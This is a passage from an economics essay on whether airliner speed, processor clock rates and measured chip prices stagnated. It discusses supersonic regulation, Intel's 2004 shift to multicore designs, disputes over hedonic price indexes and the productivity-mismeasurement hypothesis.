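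These figures weaken Thiel's explanation, at least for this decision. Airlines turned down a faster aircraft when fuel was cheap, and fuel was only a small part of the added cost of speed. They may have worried about future fuel prices, since an aircraft can stay in service for 25 years or more, but cheaper energy would still have left most of that added cost.

### Drag, sonic booms and the supersonic ban

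The Sonic Cruiser is good evidence about speeds just below Mach 1, but above that, physics and regulation also held speed down. As an aircraft approaches the speed of sound, the air flowing over parts of it becomes supersonic and forms shock waves, which steeply increase drag. Boeing delayed this increase by shaping the Sonic Cruiser so that its total cross-section changed smoothly from nose to tail. Its engineers found that even Mach 1.02 would require a bigger engine. John Roundhill of Boeing told Warwick that at Mach 1.2 or 1.6, fuel burn would be much higher and a twin-engined aircraft could not fly the distances Boeing wanted.

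The two-attribute model's formula, x · y = T, therefore fails near Mach 1. Airliners can fly faster than that, as Concorde did by cruising at about Mach 2, but each increase in speed near Mach 1 takes far more fuel than the same increase at Mach 0.8.

Supersonic aircraft also produce a sonic boom, a shock wave that people on the ground hear as a bang. In 1973 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil aircraft from exceeding Mach 1 over American land. The ban ruled out supersonic flights between New York and Los Angeles at any fare, which removed much of the reason to develop a quieter or more economical supersonic airliner. It may therefore have slowed the advance of the frontier as well as restricting which aircraft airlines could use. It is hard to say how much, since Concorde could still fly at full speed over the Atlantic and airlines never found enough demand to justify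 a successor.

The ban cannot explain why airliners stayed at Mach 0.85 when Mach 0.95 was available, because it did not apply below Mach 1. But it probably influenced what Boeing proposed, since Roundhill said concern about sonic booms was one reason for staying below the speed of sound.

In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban within 180 days and replace it with a standard based on noise. The order did not change the regulation by itself. The harder task is to decide how much noise people on the ground should have to accept. To help with that decision, NASA built the X-59, an experimental aircraft designed to reduce the boom to a quieter thump. It first flew in October 2025.

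Boom Supersonic, an American start-up, wants to sell airlines a supersonic aircraft called Overture, designed to carry 60 to 80 passengers at Mach 1.7. In January 2025, its small demonstrator, the XB-1, flew at about Mach 1.1, and the company reported that no sonic boom reached the ground. At such speeds, warmer air at lower altitude can bend the shock wave back upward. This could allow somewhat faster flights over land, although Overture would have to fly well below its top speed to benefit.

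The XB-1 carried only a pilot and used military engines of a 1950s design, so its flights provided almost no evidence about the cost of carrying passengers, which is the main uncertainty. Blake Scholl, Boom's founder, regards Concorde as an impressive demonstration but a terrible product, according to Cowen's interview with him for Conversations with Tyler, *Blake Scholl on Supersonic Flight and Fixing Broken Infrastructure*. *Huh*, from the aviation blog One Mile at a Time, accepts that the technology exists but doubts the business case for Overture. Nobody can know whether passengers will pay enough until an airline operates Overture.

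### Did air travel stagnate?

The claim of stagnation is correct about airliner speed. Gordon thought jets had become slightly slower since 1958, while according to a Macmillan textbook case, modern jets are slightly faster than the 707. Either change is tiny compared with the earlier gains. Thiel's stronger claim, that speeds fell, depends on Concorde, which only a small fraction of passengers ever flew.

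Ordinary jets kept improving. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, estimated that the average fuel burn of new jets fell by 41 percent between 1970 and 2019, after allowing for the load carried. Some of that gain could have gone into speed, as Boeing's two designs indicate. The Cessna Citation X, a business jet, is further evidence, since it could exceed Mach 0.9 in the 1990s for owners willing to pay. Supersonic passenger travel is the exception. It arguably declined rather than stagnated, since airlines had an aircraft capable of it in 1976 and none after 2003.

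Whether passengers benefited depends largely on fares, and sources disagree about how much those fell. According to Cobb, Gordon found almost no fall in the inflation-adjusted price per mile since the US government deregulated airlines in 1978. But Econlib reports that average fares per mile fell 30 percent between 1976 and 1990, and Quartz's *How airline ticket prices fell 50% in 30 years* found that the cost per mile had halved since 1978, even with newer fees included. Gordon also estimated that worse seats and new charges for bags and meals amounted to a hidden price rise of 24 percent between 2008 and 2014. Raising Quartz's figure by the full 24 percent, although it already includes some of those charges, still leaves a fall of 38 percent. Passengers therefore probably gained, though the size of the gain is uncertain.

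Better aircraft explain only part of the decline in fares. Econlib cites estimates that deregulation made fares 10 to 18 percent lower than they would have been under the old rules. For the decline in the decades before 1978, both Econlib and Gordon credit improvements in the aircraft.

Gordon estimated that US security checks since 2001 had wasted 200 million hours of passengers' time a year, or about 16 minutes for each of 750 million passengers. An aircraft 15 percent faster would save about that much time on a two-hour flight.

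Averages also hide the travellers who would have preferred faster flights at higher fares. An airline can sell extra legroom to the passengers who want it, but everyone on an aircraft travels at the same speed, so the airline can only justify a faster aircraft if enough people on the same route will pay for the time saved. Since 2003, no airline has offered a flight that crosses the Atlantic in half the usual time, even to travellers willing to pay several times the normal fare.

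## Processor clock rate before and after 2004

Unlike airlines, which would not pay for faster aircraft, buyers of personal computers paid for faster clocks for years. A processor works in steps timed by an electrical signal, and its *clock rate* is the number of these steps, or cycles, per second. A megahertz (MHz) is a million cycles per second, and a gigahertz (GHz) is a billion. Intel's PC processors went from 5 MHz in 1979 to 3.8 GHz in 2004, as Gruener noted in *Intel cancels top-speed Pentium 4 chip*. That is a factor of 760, or about 30 percent a year for 25 years. Because a higher clock rate sold more chips, raising it was part of Intel's producer objective until doing so became too expensive.

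Clock rate is one of two factors that determine how fast a processor executes instructions:

instructions per second = instructions per cycle × cycles per second

A chip that completes 1.5 instructions per cycle at 2 GHz executes 3 billion instructions a second, the same as a chip that completes one per cycle at 3 GHz. The belief that clock rate alone ranks processors is called the *megahertz myth*. Instructions per second is also only a rough guide, because some instructions do more work than others and the number completed per cycle varies from program to program. For instance, a processor waiting for data from main memory gains little from a faster clock. The usual remedy is to time real programs, as the SPEC benchmarks do.

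### A processor designed for megahertz

Processors handle instructions on a kind of assembly line, called a *pipeline*, with a different instruction at each stage. If designers divide the pipeline into more and shorter stages, each stage has less to do and the clock can run faster. But a longer pipeline loses more cycles when the processor wrongly guesses which of two directions a program will take at a branch, because it has to discard the instructions it started after that guess and refill the pipeline.

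Intel's Pentium 4, released in November 2000, had a 20-stage pipeline, twice as long as the Pentium III's, to allow higher clock rates. Its designers, Hinton, Sager and colleagues, wrote in *The Microarchitecture of the Pentium 4 Processor* that 50 percent more frequency might give only 30 percent more performance. They also compared a 1.5 GHz Pentium 4 with a 1 GHz Pentium III. The last column of the table below divides their results by 1.5 to give the work done per cycle.

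| Test | Pentium 4 performance (Pentium III = 1) | Work per cycle (Pentium III = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Content creation software | 1.13 | 0.75 |
| SPEC, integer programs | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| MP3 encoding | 1.25 | 0.83 |
| Video editing | 1.38 | 0.92 |
| 3D games | 1.43 | 0.95 |
| Video encoding | 1.47 | 0.98 |
| SPEC, floating-point programs | 1.75 | 1.17 |

A buyer who went by clock rate would have expected 50 percent more performance on every program, but only the floating-point programs, which do scientific and engineering arithmetic, showed that large a gain. Goodhart's law fits this case only in part, because clock rate overstated the improvement but the new chip still performed better in every test.

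Steve Pawlowski of Intel said years later, in The Register's *Happy 40th birthday, Intel 4004!*, that the long pipeline may have been a marketing decision, but "that's what people bought at the time". Keith Josephson, of the system builder Ion Computer Systems, described buyers similarly. He told CRN, for *Intel Shifts Focus From 4GHz P4 To Dual-Core Processors*, that customers had had little to judge processors by except megahertz and the size of the cache, a small, fast memory on the chip. Early Pentium 4s used perhaps 40 to 60 watts, so the power needed for a fast clock did not yet seem a serious problem. Sam Altman of OpenAI later compared the race for parameter counts in AI with the earlier race for clock speed.

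The race was a problem for AMD, Intel's main rival, whose Athlon chips did more work per cycle. AMD complained that Intel had "devalued the meaning of megahertz" and claimed that a 1.4 GHz Athlon beat a 1.7 GHz Pentium 4 on office software, according to eWeek's *AMD Counters Intels Moves With High-End Athlon*. In October 2001, AMD began naming its chips by performance rating instead of clock rate. The Athlon XP 1500+ ran at 1.33 GHz and the 1800+ at 1.53 GHz, as Shimpi (2001) listed in *AMD's Athlon XP*. Officially, the ratings compared the new chips with older Athlons, but InternetNews' *AMD Bows Its Own XP with Athlon* reported that people widely took them as Pentium 4 equivalents. AMD would not approve a motherboard whose start-up screen displayed the actual clock rate, according to Tom's Hardware's *Performance Matters*.

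Shimpi thought the first ratings were conservative, but each was still a single number, and AMD, the seller, now chose it. From the 1500+ to the 1800+, the rating rose by 20 percent and the clock rate by 15 percent, although performance rarely rises faster than clock rate in chips of the same design. AMD also promised to stay open about clock rates, but a month later it left the 1900+'s rate of 1.6 GHz out of its press release, as The Register pointed out in *AMD cloaks Athlon 1900+ clock speed* (2001).

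### Power and the end of Dennard scaling

A processor's transistors use energy each time they switch. The resulting *dynamic power* is

P = a · C · V² · f

where C is the capacitance (the amount of charge the circuits hold per volt), V the supply voltage, f the clock frequency and a the share of the circuits that switch in an average cycle. Voltage matters most because it enters as a square.

For decades, chipmakers could raise clock rates by making transistors smaller. In 1974 Robert Dennard of IBM proposed reducing voltage in proportion to the transistor's dimensions, an approach now called *Dennard scaling*. Suppose a new generation shrinks both by 30 percent. Capacitance per transistor also falls by 30 percent, and the transistors can switch about 1.43 times as fast. Power per transistor falls to 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.43 = 0.49 of its old value. Each transistor also takes up 0.49 of the old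 area, so a chip of the same size holds twice as many transistors and runs 43 percent faster without using more power. If the voltage stays the same, power per transistor does not fall, and a chip of the same size uses twice as much power.

Voltage became hard to reduce because transistors leak current. To switch quickly at a lower voltage, a transistor has to turn on more easily, and then it no longer turns off completely. IBM's Bernard Meyerson told the New York Times in 2004 that "classical scaling is dead." By then some layers in a transistor were only five or six atoms thick, and current passed through them even when the transistor was off, according to The Kurzweil Library's summary of the newspaper's report, *Intel's Big Shift After Hitting Technical Wall* (2004).

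*CPU DB*, a 2012 study by Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues of 790 processors in a Stanford database, found that voltage had never followed Dennard's rule closely. Makers held it at 5 volts until transistor features reached about 0.6 micrometres. It then fell roughly with the square root of feature size, and seems to have fallen even more slowly from 0.13 micrometres. Designers also raised frequency much faster than the rule allowed. Between Intel's 386 of 1985 and the Pentium 4, features shrank 16 times, voltage fell about 4 times and frequency rose 200 times, which should have multiplied power per unit of area by 16 × 200 / 4² = 200. Designers held the increase to a factor of about 32, partly by stopping the clock in idle parts of the chip, which still left far more heat to remove from each square millimetre.

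At this point, adding a second core (another complete processor on the same chip) became a better use of power than raising the clock rate. A faster clock usually needs a higher voltage, and a slower clock can run at a lower one. The voltages in the table below are plausible assumptions.

| Design | Frequency | Voltage | Power | Maximum throughput | Energy per operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
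| One core | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One faster core | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.45 | 1.2 | 1.21 |
| Two slower cores | 0.8 | 0.85 | 1.16 | 1.6 | 0.72 |

The faster core needs 1.2 × 1.1² = 1.45 times the power to do at most 20 percent more work. Two slower cores do up to 60 percent more work for 2 × 0.8 × 0.85² = 1.16 times the power. They need about twice as many transistors, but manufacturers could still fit more on each new generation of chips. The calculation leaves out leakage, which Danowitz and colleagues put at around 30 percent of dynamic power in a well-optimized design.

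### The cancellations of 2004

Intel began moving some of its engineers away from clock rate before power consumption forced it to. In 2001 a team in Haifa proposed a laptop processor designed from scratch for long battery life. Clark (2003), in *Change of Pace -- Big Bet Behind Intel Comeback*, described "very long and very emotional arguments" with engineers whose egos were closely tied to the speed rating of their chips. The Pentium M, released in March 2003, used less than a third of the power of earlier chips. At 1.7 GHz it roughly matched older laptop chips running at 2.4 GHz, and Intel charged $182 more for it. Laptop buyers paid extra despite the lower clock rate because they wanted smaller machines that ran longer on a battery. Here Intel redirected its effort, as the makers of cars and airliners did.

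On the desktop, though, Intel kept raising clock rates. Shortly before the 3 GHz Pentium 4 went on sale in 2002, the analyst Mike Feibus said that Intel could raise its clock rate "almost at will", according to eWeek's *AMD Gets the Word Out Early on 2 New Athlons*. To reach still higher frequencies, Intel's designers lengthened the pipeline of the next version, code-named Prescott, to 31 stages (Intel Technology Journal, 2004), but the chip ran hot.

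In May 2004 Intel cancelled Tejas, the planned successor to Prescott, along with Jayhawk, a related server chip. A spokeswoman described the move as "reprioritizing our resources" toward dual-core chips, Semiconductor Digest (2004) reported. According to R&D World's *Intel Scraps Tejas, Will Focus On Dual-Core Processors*, the decision appeared to stem from trouble making high-frequency chips with Intel's newest manufacturing process and from those chips' power consumption. Intel brought its dual-core designs forward by 12 to 18 months. It also began selling processors under model numbers that year, three years after AMD.

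The 4 GHz Pentium 4 was due at the end of 2004. Intel postponed it in July and cancelled it in October, leaving 3.8 GHz as the top speed. In *Intel Cancels 4-GHz Pentium 4* (Hachman, 2004), an Intel spokesman said the cancellation was symbolically tough "because of the magic 'four' number". Craig Barrett, the chief executive, attributed it to excessive heat in an interview for *Intels Barrett* (Gibson, 2004), saying, "You can't continue to run more transistors faster." Inside Intel, people called the change "the right-hand turn".

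Intel had probably not reached a physical limit at 4 GHz. Alienware, which made computers for gamers, already sold a Pentium 4 system that it had pushed to 4 GHz, and hobbyists had reached 6 GHz, according to CDRinfo's *Intel kills plans for 4GHz Pentium* (2004). In the same article, the analyst Dean McCarron said that Intel could probably have made the chip, but would have had to spend heavily on testing that it worked in all conditions and would have sold only a few thousand before dual-core chips arrived. Each further increase in clock rate also required steeply more power, which many customers would not accept. Pawlowski recalled that server customers would not accept more than 130 watts per processor, and that desktop customers' limits were lower. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) named power as the main reason for the slowdown in clock rates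 and described further increases as economically questionable.

This makes processors a mixed case. Unlike the airlines that turned down the Sonic Cruiser, Intel's customers, at least on the desktop, would have welcomed more speed. They turned to other attributes only because physical limits had made speed so difficult to increase.

### What observers made of the change

Most of the press described a change of method, not an end to improvements in computing. John Markoff of the New York Times wrote that the failure of Tejas signalled that Intel "may have wrung all of the performance possible from its approach", as quoted in MacDailyNews' *Intel hits ‘thermal wall’ with inefficient microprocessors* (2004). His assessment still looks right if "its approach" means long pipelines and high clock rates. In the same article, he reported that Intel would seek more computing power by putting several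 processors on a chip.

Optimistic forecasts of clock rate were less accurate. The Register's *Intel decides speed matters less these days, kills 4GHz Pentium* reported the October cancellation but forecast that Intel would probably pass 4 GHz in 2006. Intel instead replaced the Pentium 4 that year with the Core 2 Duo, which had a lower clock rate. A columnist in Computerwoche's *Ahead of the Curve* later congratulated buyers on "seeing through the ploy" of the Pentium 4 design. That gives desktop buyers too much credit, since by Pawlowski's account they had been asking for the processor with the highest clock rate. The resistance he remembered came from customers with limited power and cooling.

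Intel's claim that it had been shifting away from clock rate for two or three years is partly true. The Pentium M supports it, but Prescott and Tejas do not, and Pawlowski said that Intel was "still pushing megahertz" in 2005, when its designs were least competitive.

### Performance per core since 2004

Preshing on Programming's *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* (2012) adjusted SPEC scores from different years to a common scale. The scores measure *single-threaded* performance, the speed of a program that runs as one sequence of instructions and so uses one core. The last column below is the score divided by the clock rate.

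| Date | Processor | Clock rate (GHz) | Adjusted score | Score per GHz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2004 | Pentium 4 | 3.20 | 8.1 | 2.5 |
| Jul 2006 | Core 2 Duo E6300 | 1.87 | 11.4 | 6.1 |
| Sep 2008 | Core 2 Duo T9600 | 2.80 | 17.9 | 6.4 |
| Jul 2010 | Core i3-540 | 3.07 | 24.3 | 7.9 |
| Jun 2011 | Pentium G850 | 2.90 | 31.7 | 10.9 |

An observer of clock rate would have reported a 9 percent decline from 2004 to 2011, while the score nearly quadrupled. The 2006 chip scored 41 percent higher than the Pentium 4 with a clock 42 percent slower. Score growth did slow, however. Scores rose 28-fold between 1996 and 2004, or about 52 percent a year, and then by about 20 percent a year. At the earlier rate, the 2011 score would have been around 21 times the 2004 score instead of 3.9 times.

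Danowitz and colleagues also found that single-core performance rose with each new design from 2005 to 2011, even after adjusting for differences in frequency and cache size. They credited improvements such as extra execution units and on-chip memory controllers. But part of the measured gain came from software. Scores on one SPEC program, Libquantum, rose 18-fold on unchanged hardware as improvements were made to compilers, which translate programs into processor instructions. Many testers also let the compiler split programs across cores automatically, which inflates scores meant to measure a single core. The true slowdown may therefore have been somewhat worse than SPEC results show.

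According to the same study, transistor circuits kept getting faster after 2004, but Intel went back to shorter pipelines that did more in each cycle, so clock rate did not reflect the improvement. Before 2004, clock rate had overstated how much circuits were improving. If designers had raised frequency only as fast as the circuits sped up, processors in 2012 would have run at about 500 MHz. The rest of the increase, a factor of about six for a 3 GHz chip, came from more parallel circuits and from pipelines that did less in each cycle.

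The Shape of Code's *CPU frequency not relevant to SPEC benchmark performance* (2025) found that SPEC scores have kept improving although clock rates have largely stopped rising. The analysis covers 9,161 results for integer programs, according to ACCU, a programmers' association. Intel's Core i9-14900KS, released in 2024, can reach 6.2 GHz in short bursts, 63 percent more than the fastest Pentium 4. That increase took two decades, whereas one of the same size used to take about two years.

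### Several cores and the software that could not use them

Total computing per chip grew faster than the speed of one core. The first dual-core desktop chips of 2005, sold as the Pentium D, ran at 2.8 to 3.2 GHz, according to Abort Retry Fail's *Chipzilla eats an Apple*. Two cores at 3.2 GHz provide 1.68 times as many cycles per second as one at 3.8 GHz. The Pentium G850, a cheap dual-core chip from 2011, had up to 7.8 times the total capacity of the 2004 Pentium 4. The Core i9-14900KS has 24 cores of two kinds. Multiplying a single-core score by the number of cores gives only an upper limit because, as The Shape of Code points out, a core running alone can use memory bandwidth that it would normally share with the others.

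Energy use improved too, but less steadily. Danowitz and colleagues found that power per unit of area started to fall after 2005. They also compared actual chips with a scaled-up 386 to estimate the savings from better circuits and design, which had levelled off at a factor of about eight. They called this "not a good sign" for future performance, since smaller transistors were also saving less energy than before.

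How much a user gained from the extra cores depended on the software. Let p be the share of a program's running time that programmers can divide evenly between two cores. On the two slower cores from the earlier example, each at 80 percent of the original frequency, the program's speed relative to the original single core is

speed = 1 / ((1 − p)/0.8 + p/1.6)

This is a version of Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl.

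| Share of the program that can be divided | Speed on two slower cores |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 |
| 40% | 1.00 |
| 67% | 1.20 |
| 90% | 1.45 |
| 100% | 1.60 |

On a dual-core chip with a 20 percent slower clock, a program that cannot be divided between the cores runs 20 percent slower than on the original single core. It runs as fast as before if 40 percent of its work can be divided, and as fast as on a single core with a 20 percent faster clock if two thirds can. Few programs in 2005 could be divided that much. Most software was written for a single core, so owners of a Pentium D mainly noticed the difference when they ran several programs at once.

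Some programs can be rewritten to use more cores, but extra cores do not help when each step needs the result of the one before. Chipmakers partly compensated by letting one core run at a higher frequency when the others were idle, and by increasing the work done per cycle. By the adjusted SPEC scores, a sequential calculation that took a full day in early 2004 took about six hours in mid-2011. It would have taken little more than an hour if performance had kept improving at the rate of the eight years before 2004.

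## Chip prices and productivity in official statistics

Clock rates stopped rising in about 2004, and within a few years an official statistic seemed to show that chips had almost stopped getting cheaper too. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) used to publish a separate index for microprocessors within its Producer Price Index (PPI), which tracks the prices that American producers receive. The microprocessor index fell 48 percent a year from 2000 to 2004, 26 percent a year from 2004 to 2009, and only 6 percent a year from 2009 to 2013. It was probably missing improvements in quality, though economists disagree about how large they were. The index had looked like better evidence of stagnation than clock rates because a price index is supposed to allow for changes in quality.

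### How a matched-model index works

A 2012 chip is a different product from a 2011 chip, so comparing average prices would mix changes in price with changes in quality. A *matched-model index* avoids this by taking only the models on sale in both periods and averaging their price changes.

This method captures technical progress only through its effect on the prices of older models. Suppose last year's chip cost $300, and this year its maker introduces a chip with 40 percent more performance at the same price. The table shows two things the maker might do with the old chip.

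| | Old chip, last year | Old chip, this year | New chip, this year | Change in index | Change in price of performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker cuts the old price | $300 | $214 | $300 | −29% | −29% |
| Maker keeps the old price | $300 | $300 | $300 | 0% | −29% |

Suppose a maker releases a chip that costs $300, the same as its old chip, and performs 40 percent better. A buyer of the new chip pays 29 percent less per unit of performance, since 300/1.4 is about 214. If the maker cuts the old chip's price to $214, the price index falls by the right amount. If the old chip stays at $300, the index does not change, because the new chip has no price from last year to compare with. The next year, statisticians can compare the new chip's price only with its own earlier price, so the index still misses the improvement. A maker who did this every year for five years would raise performance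 per dollar more than fivefold while the index stayed flat.

### Intel's list prices stop falling

Intel, the dominant maker of PC processors, became less likely to cut a chip's price soon after introducing it. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017), in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, examined its list prices for desktop chips. Within a year of introduction, Intel had cut the price of every model introduced in 2000 and 2001, about 60 percent of those introduced from 2004 to 2009, and about 20 percent of those introduced from 2010 to 2012.

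*Hedonic Price Indexes under Static Pricing*, a BLS working paper (Adams and Sawyer, 2024), gives an example. Intel introduced the i5-6400 in 2015 at $182 and replaced it in 2017 with the i5-7400 at the same price. The newer chip had a base clock rate of 3.0 GHz instead of 2.7 GHz, with the same core count, cache and power rating.

Nobody outside Intel knows why its list prices became so rigid. Intel may have decided to earn more from its older models, or it may have kept list prices fixed while giving large customers bigger discounts as a chip aged. In either case, a matched-model index based on list prices would be inaccurate. BLS did not disclose which prices it used, but Byrne and colleagues could reproduce the trend in its index from Intel's list prices alone.

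They also considered whether the index might be right because better chips had become much more expensive to develop. But the average list price of newly introduced chips fell by 11 percent a year between 2000 and 2013. If quality-adjusted prices had stopped falling, each faster chip would have had to cost more than the one before it.

### Estimating the price of performance

To measure quality directly, Byrne and colleagues used SPEC benchmark scores. They found scores for 177 Intel desktop models, about half of those introduced from 2000 to 2013. For each pair of adjacent years they estimated

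ln(price) = a + b · ln(SPEC score) + d · (second year) + error

The variable "second year" is 1 for prices from the later year and 0 for prices from the earlier one, so d measures how much the price of a chip with a given score changed between the two years. The preferred estimates use only the prices from each chip's first four quarters on sale, before list prices had much time to become outdated. From 2010 to 2011, d was −1.03, which corresponds to a 64 percent fall in price.

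The next table compares their results with the official index. The last two rows replace the SPEC score with seven technical characteristics, including clock rate, number of cores, cache size and power.

| Annual price change | 2000–04 | 2004–09 | 2009–13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official index (PPI) | −48% | −26% | −6% |
| SPEC score, first-year prices | −42% | −46% | −42% |
| SPEC score, all prices | −40% | −42% | −27% |
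| Characteristics, first-year prices | −41% | −18% | −14% |
| Characteristics, all prices | −41% | −25% | −12% |

Byrne, Oliner and Sichel's preferred index, in the second row, fell by 42 percent a year from 2009 to 2013, seven times as fast as the official index. The working-paper version, *How Fast are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (2015), gave annual declines of 43 percent for their index and 8 percent for the official one from 2008 to 2013.

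All the methods roughly agree for 2000 to 2004, when Intel was still cutting the prices of old chips. After that, the results depend most on whether a method measures quality with a benchmark or with technical characteristics. Byrne and colleagues used the equation with characteristics to calculate how much chip quality had improved. The resulting curve looked much like a chart of clock rate, even though clock rate was only one of the seven characteristics. The curve rose slowly from 2004 to 2010 and was flat afterward. They concluded that the equation was missing the ways in which Intel had improved its chips since 2004.

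But their own equation probably exaggerates the fall in prices. For 2009 to 2013 they estimated b at about 2.6, which means a chip with a 1 percent higher score cost about 2.6 percent more. With that coefficient, the new chip in the earlier example counts as a price cut of 58 percent, twice the fall in the price of performance. The coefficient is so high because Intel charged a large premium for its best chips, which often had other advantages that the score did not reflect.

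Dividing price by performance gives a smaller number. Byrne and colleagues estimate that SPEC performance grew 29 percent a year from 2004 to 2013. Combined with the 11 percent annual fall in the list price of new chips, this implies that the price per unit of performance fell about 31 percent a year. The fall was also uneven. By their preferred method, prices fell 22 percent from 2012 to 2013, the last year in the data, about a third of the fall two years earlier.

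### The case that price declines slowed

In *Measuring Moore's Law* (2021), Kenneth Flamm, an economist at the University of Texas at Austin, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from the same kind of data. He compared list prices month by month for all of Intel's desktop chips, whether or not they had a SPEC score. He controlled for about a dozen characteristics and for each chip's *architecture*, the basic design shared by a family of models. Quality-adjusted prices fell by about 50 percent a year from the end of 2001 to April 2004, but by only 3.5 percent a year from November 2010 to July 2014. The rate of decline fluctuated in between, and prices fell by 35 percent a year from 2006 to 2009, when Intel replaced the Pentium 4.

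Flamm also used internet retailers' prices to test whether Intel was giving hidden discounts on older chips. If it was, retail prices should have started to fall relative to list prices as chips aged. He compared the two for 163 models and found no such change after 2006. But his retail data end in 2010, just before list prices became most rigid, and large computer makers may have received discounts that never reached retailers.

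His main objection to the benchmark method is that it leaves out variables that affect price. Two chips with the same score can cost different amounts to make because they have different numbers of cores or amounts of cache. To illustrate the problem, he simulated 10 million chips whose prices fell by $10 for any given set of characteristics. Four regressions that controlled for the relevant characteristics all estimated a fall of about $10, but one that controlled only for speed estimated a fall of $75. The simulation shows that the bias can be large, but it doesn't measure the bias for Intel's real chips.

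In *A new approach for quality-adjusting PPI microprocessors*, BLS economists Sawyer and So (2018) tested the benchmark method on Intel's prices for 2009 to 2013. They first repeated Byrne and colleagues' calculation and got a similar result, an annual fall of 45 percent. They then pointed out that the SPEC "speed" score mostly measures how fast a chip completes one task. A $117 chip with two cores and a $999 chip with eight had almost the same speed score, but the expensive chip's "rate" score, which measures how much work a chip does on many tasks at once, was two and a half times as high.

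Their estimates depended heavily on the choice of variables:

| Quality measured by | Annual price change, 2009–13 |
|---|---|
| SPEC speed score | −45% |
| SPEC rate score | −30% |
| Both scores and seven characteristics | −9% |
| Average of all 512 combinations of these nine variables | −14% |

No other combination produced as large a fall as the speed score alone did. Byrne and colleagues had reported that using the rate score made little difference to their results, so the two teams also disagree about the effect of that choice.

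### Controlling for progress

Flamm and the BLS economists object convincingly to the 42 percent figure, but their alternatives have the opposite problem. An equation that controls for too much can treat progress as a fixed characteristic.

Flamm's equation has a separate constant for each architecture. When Intel introduced a better architecture at an unchanged price, the new architecture's constant absorbed any improvement that the other characteristics did not capture. His index could then detect only price changes within a family of chips, and Intel had largely stopped changing prices that way. Knittel had left engine size out of his equation for cars to avoid the same problem.

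Sawyer and So's nine-variable equation has a related weakness. In three of its four regressions, the predicted price was slightly lower for a chip that scored 1 percent higher on both SPEC tests with the same clock rates, cores and cache. The equation therefore did not count more work per cycle as an improvement, although this was one of the main ways Intel had improved its processors since 2004.

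A cruder comparison needs no regression, so it avoids these problems. Adams and Sawyer report average scores on PassMark, another performance benchmark, for Intel chips in fixed price ranges. For chips listed at $200 to $299, the average rose from 3,484 in early 2009 to 11,221 in late 2019. The price of a unit of PassMark performance therefore fell by about 69 percent, or roughly 10 percent a year. Chips listed at $300 to $399 improved at almost the same rate. These averages include older chips still on the price list, and they cover a longer period than the other estimates. They also count extra cores at full value, even if a buyer's software could not use them.

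The official index very likely understated the fall in chip prices after 2009, since manufacturers kept releasing better chips at similar or lower prices. But the decline probably slowed. Of the estimates for 2009 to 2013, only those based on the speed score with first-year prices show a fall as fast as in the early 2000s. An annual decline of 10 to 30 percent seems more plausible than one of 6 or 42 percent, although that range is too wide to determine how much innovation had slowed.

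According to Flamm, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) stopped publishing the microprocessor index in April 2015, apparently for confidentiality reasons. It has since changed its method for the microprocessor prices that go into the Producer Price Index (PPI). Adams and Sawyer explain that BLS now uses a regression similar in form to Byrne and colleagues' and drops chips more than 15 months old. The regression controls for a benchmark score and selected technical characteristics, and BLS plans to reselect the variables each quarter. BLS has thus accepted that matched models fail when prices do not change during a product's life, but not the 42 percent figure, which Sawyer and So considered a likely outlier.

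### Prices, costs and profit margins

Even a perfect price index would not track technical progress exactly, because prices also move with profit margins. *Shifting Trends in Semiconductor Prices and the Pace of Technological Progress* (2008), which the economist Ana Aizcorbe wrote with Oliner and Sichel, attributes part of the swing in chip prices around 2000 to changes in Intel's margins.

Suppose a chip costs $50 to make and sells for $100, and better manufacturing cuts the cost to $35. If the maker keeps its margin at 50 percent of the price, the price falls by 30 percent, to $70. If it raises its margin to 60 percent, the price falls by only 12.5 percent, to $87.50. The technical progress is the same in both cases, but buyers get less of the benefit in the second.

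Something like this may have happened after 2010. Flamm reports that Intel then began a determined effort to raise its margins, with some success, while AMD was a much weaker competitor than before. In 2015, Intel showed investors figures in which its cost per transistor fell 13 percent a year between its 2010 and 2012 manufacturing processes, and 19 percent a year over the next two years. Both declines are much faster than the 3.5 percent annual fall in Flamm's price index.

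Intel's cost figures are not very reliable, however. In 2012 it told investors that its cost per transistor had fallen by 89 percent over the previous four generations of manufacturing, but in 2015 it put the fall over the same four generations at 74 percent. Flamm suspects the company had switched to a theoretical measure of how tightly it could pack transistors. He also points to evidence of slower progress elsewhere in the industry. Contract prices for Korean exports of DRAM, the main type of computer memory, fell by 38 percent a year from 2005 to 2011 and then rose by about 2 percent a year until 2016. But by 2011 three companies made at least 80 percent of the world's DRAM, so weaker competition could explain some of that change.

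### The productivity slowdown

Byrne and colleagues expected their corrected chip index to barely change real GDP growth, because most chips go into other products and GDP does not count those chips directly. But many people also used mismeasurement to explain the much larger disappointment in productivity growth.

Labor productivity is output per hour of work. In *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown* (2017), the economist Chad Syverson put its growth in the United States at 2.8 percent a year from 1995 to 2004 and 1.3 percent a year from 2005 to 2015. He calculated that if the faster rate had continued, output in 2015 would have been about $3 trillion higher, or more than $9,000 per person.

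According to the *mismeasurement hypothesis*, much of this output exists but official statistics leave it out. GDP values goods at their market prices. Companies such as Google and Facebook charge users nothing and compete for their attention, which they sell to advertisers, so most of what users gain never enters GDP. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist at the time, cited photography. People took about 80 billion photos in 2000 and 1.6 trillion in 2015, while the cost of a photo fell from around 50 cents to almost nothing. Photography's contribution to GDP fell because people stopped paying for film and developing.

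Price indexes could add to the problem. Statisticians calculate real output by dividing spending by a price index, so an index that misses quality improvements makes output look smaller than it is.

This argument shows that GDP misses some benefits, but explaining a slowdown takes more. In any period,

measured growth = true growth − understatement

If statistics understate growth by the same amount every year, growth looks lower than it is but does not appear to slow. For true growth to have continued at its old rate after 2004, statistics would have had to understate annual growth by 1.5 percentage points more than they did before.

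### Tests of the mismeasurement hypothesis

Syverson tested whether uncounted digital goods explained the slowdown in productivity growth, which had occurred in dozens of countries. If they did, the slowdown should have been larger in countries that used or produced more information technology, but he found no such relationship. He also collected estimates of how much internet users gained beyond what they paid, and these fell far short of $3 trillion.

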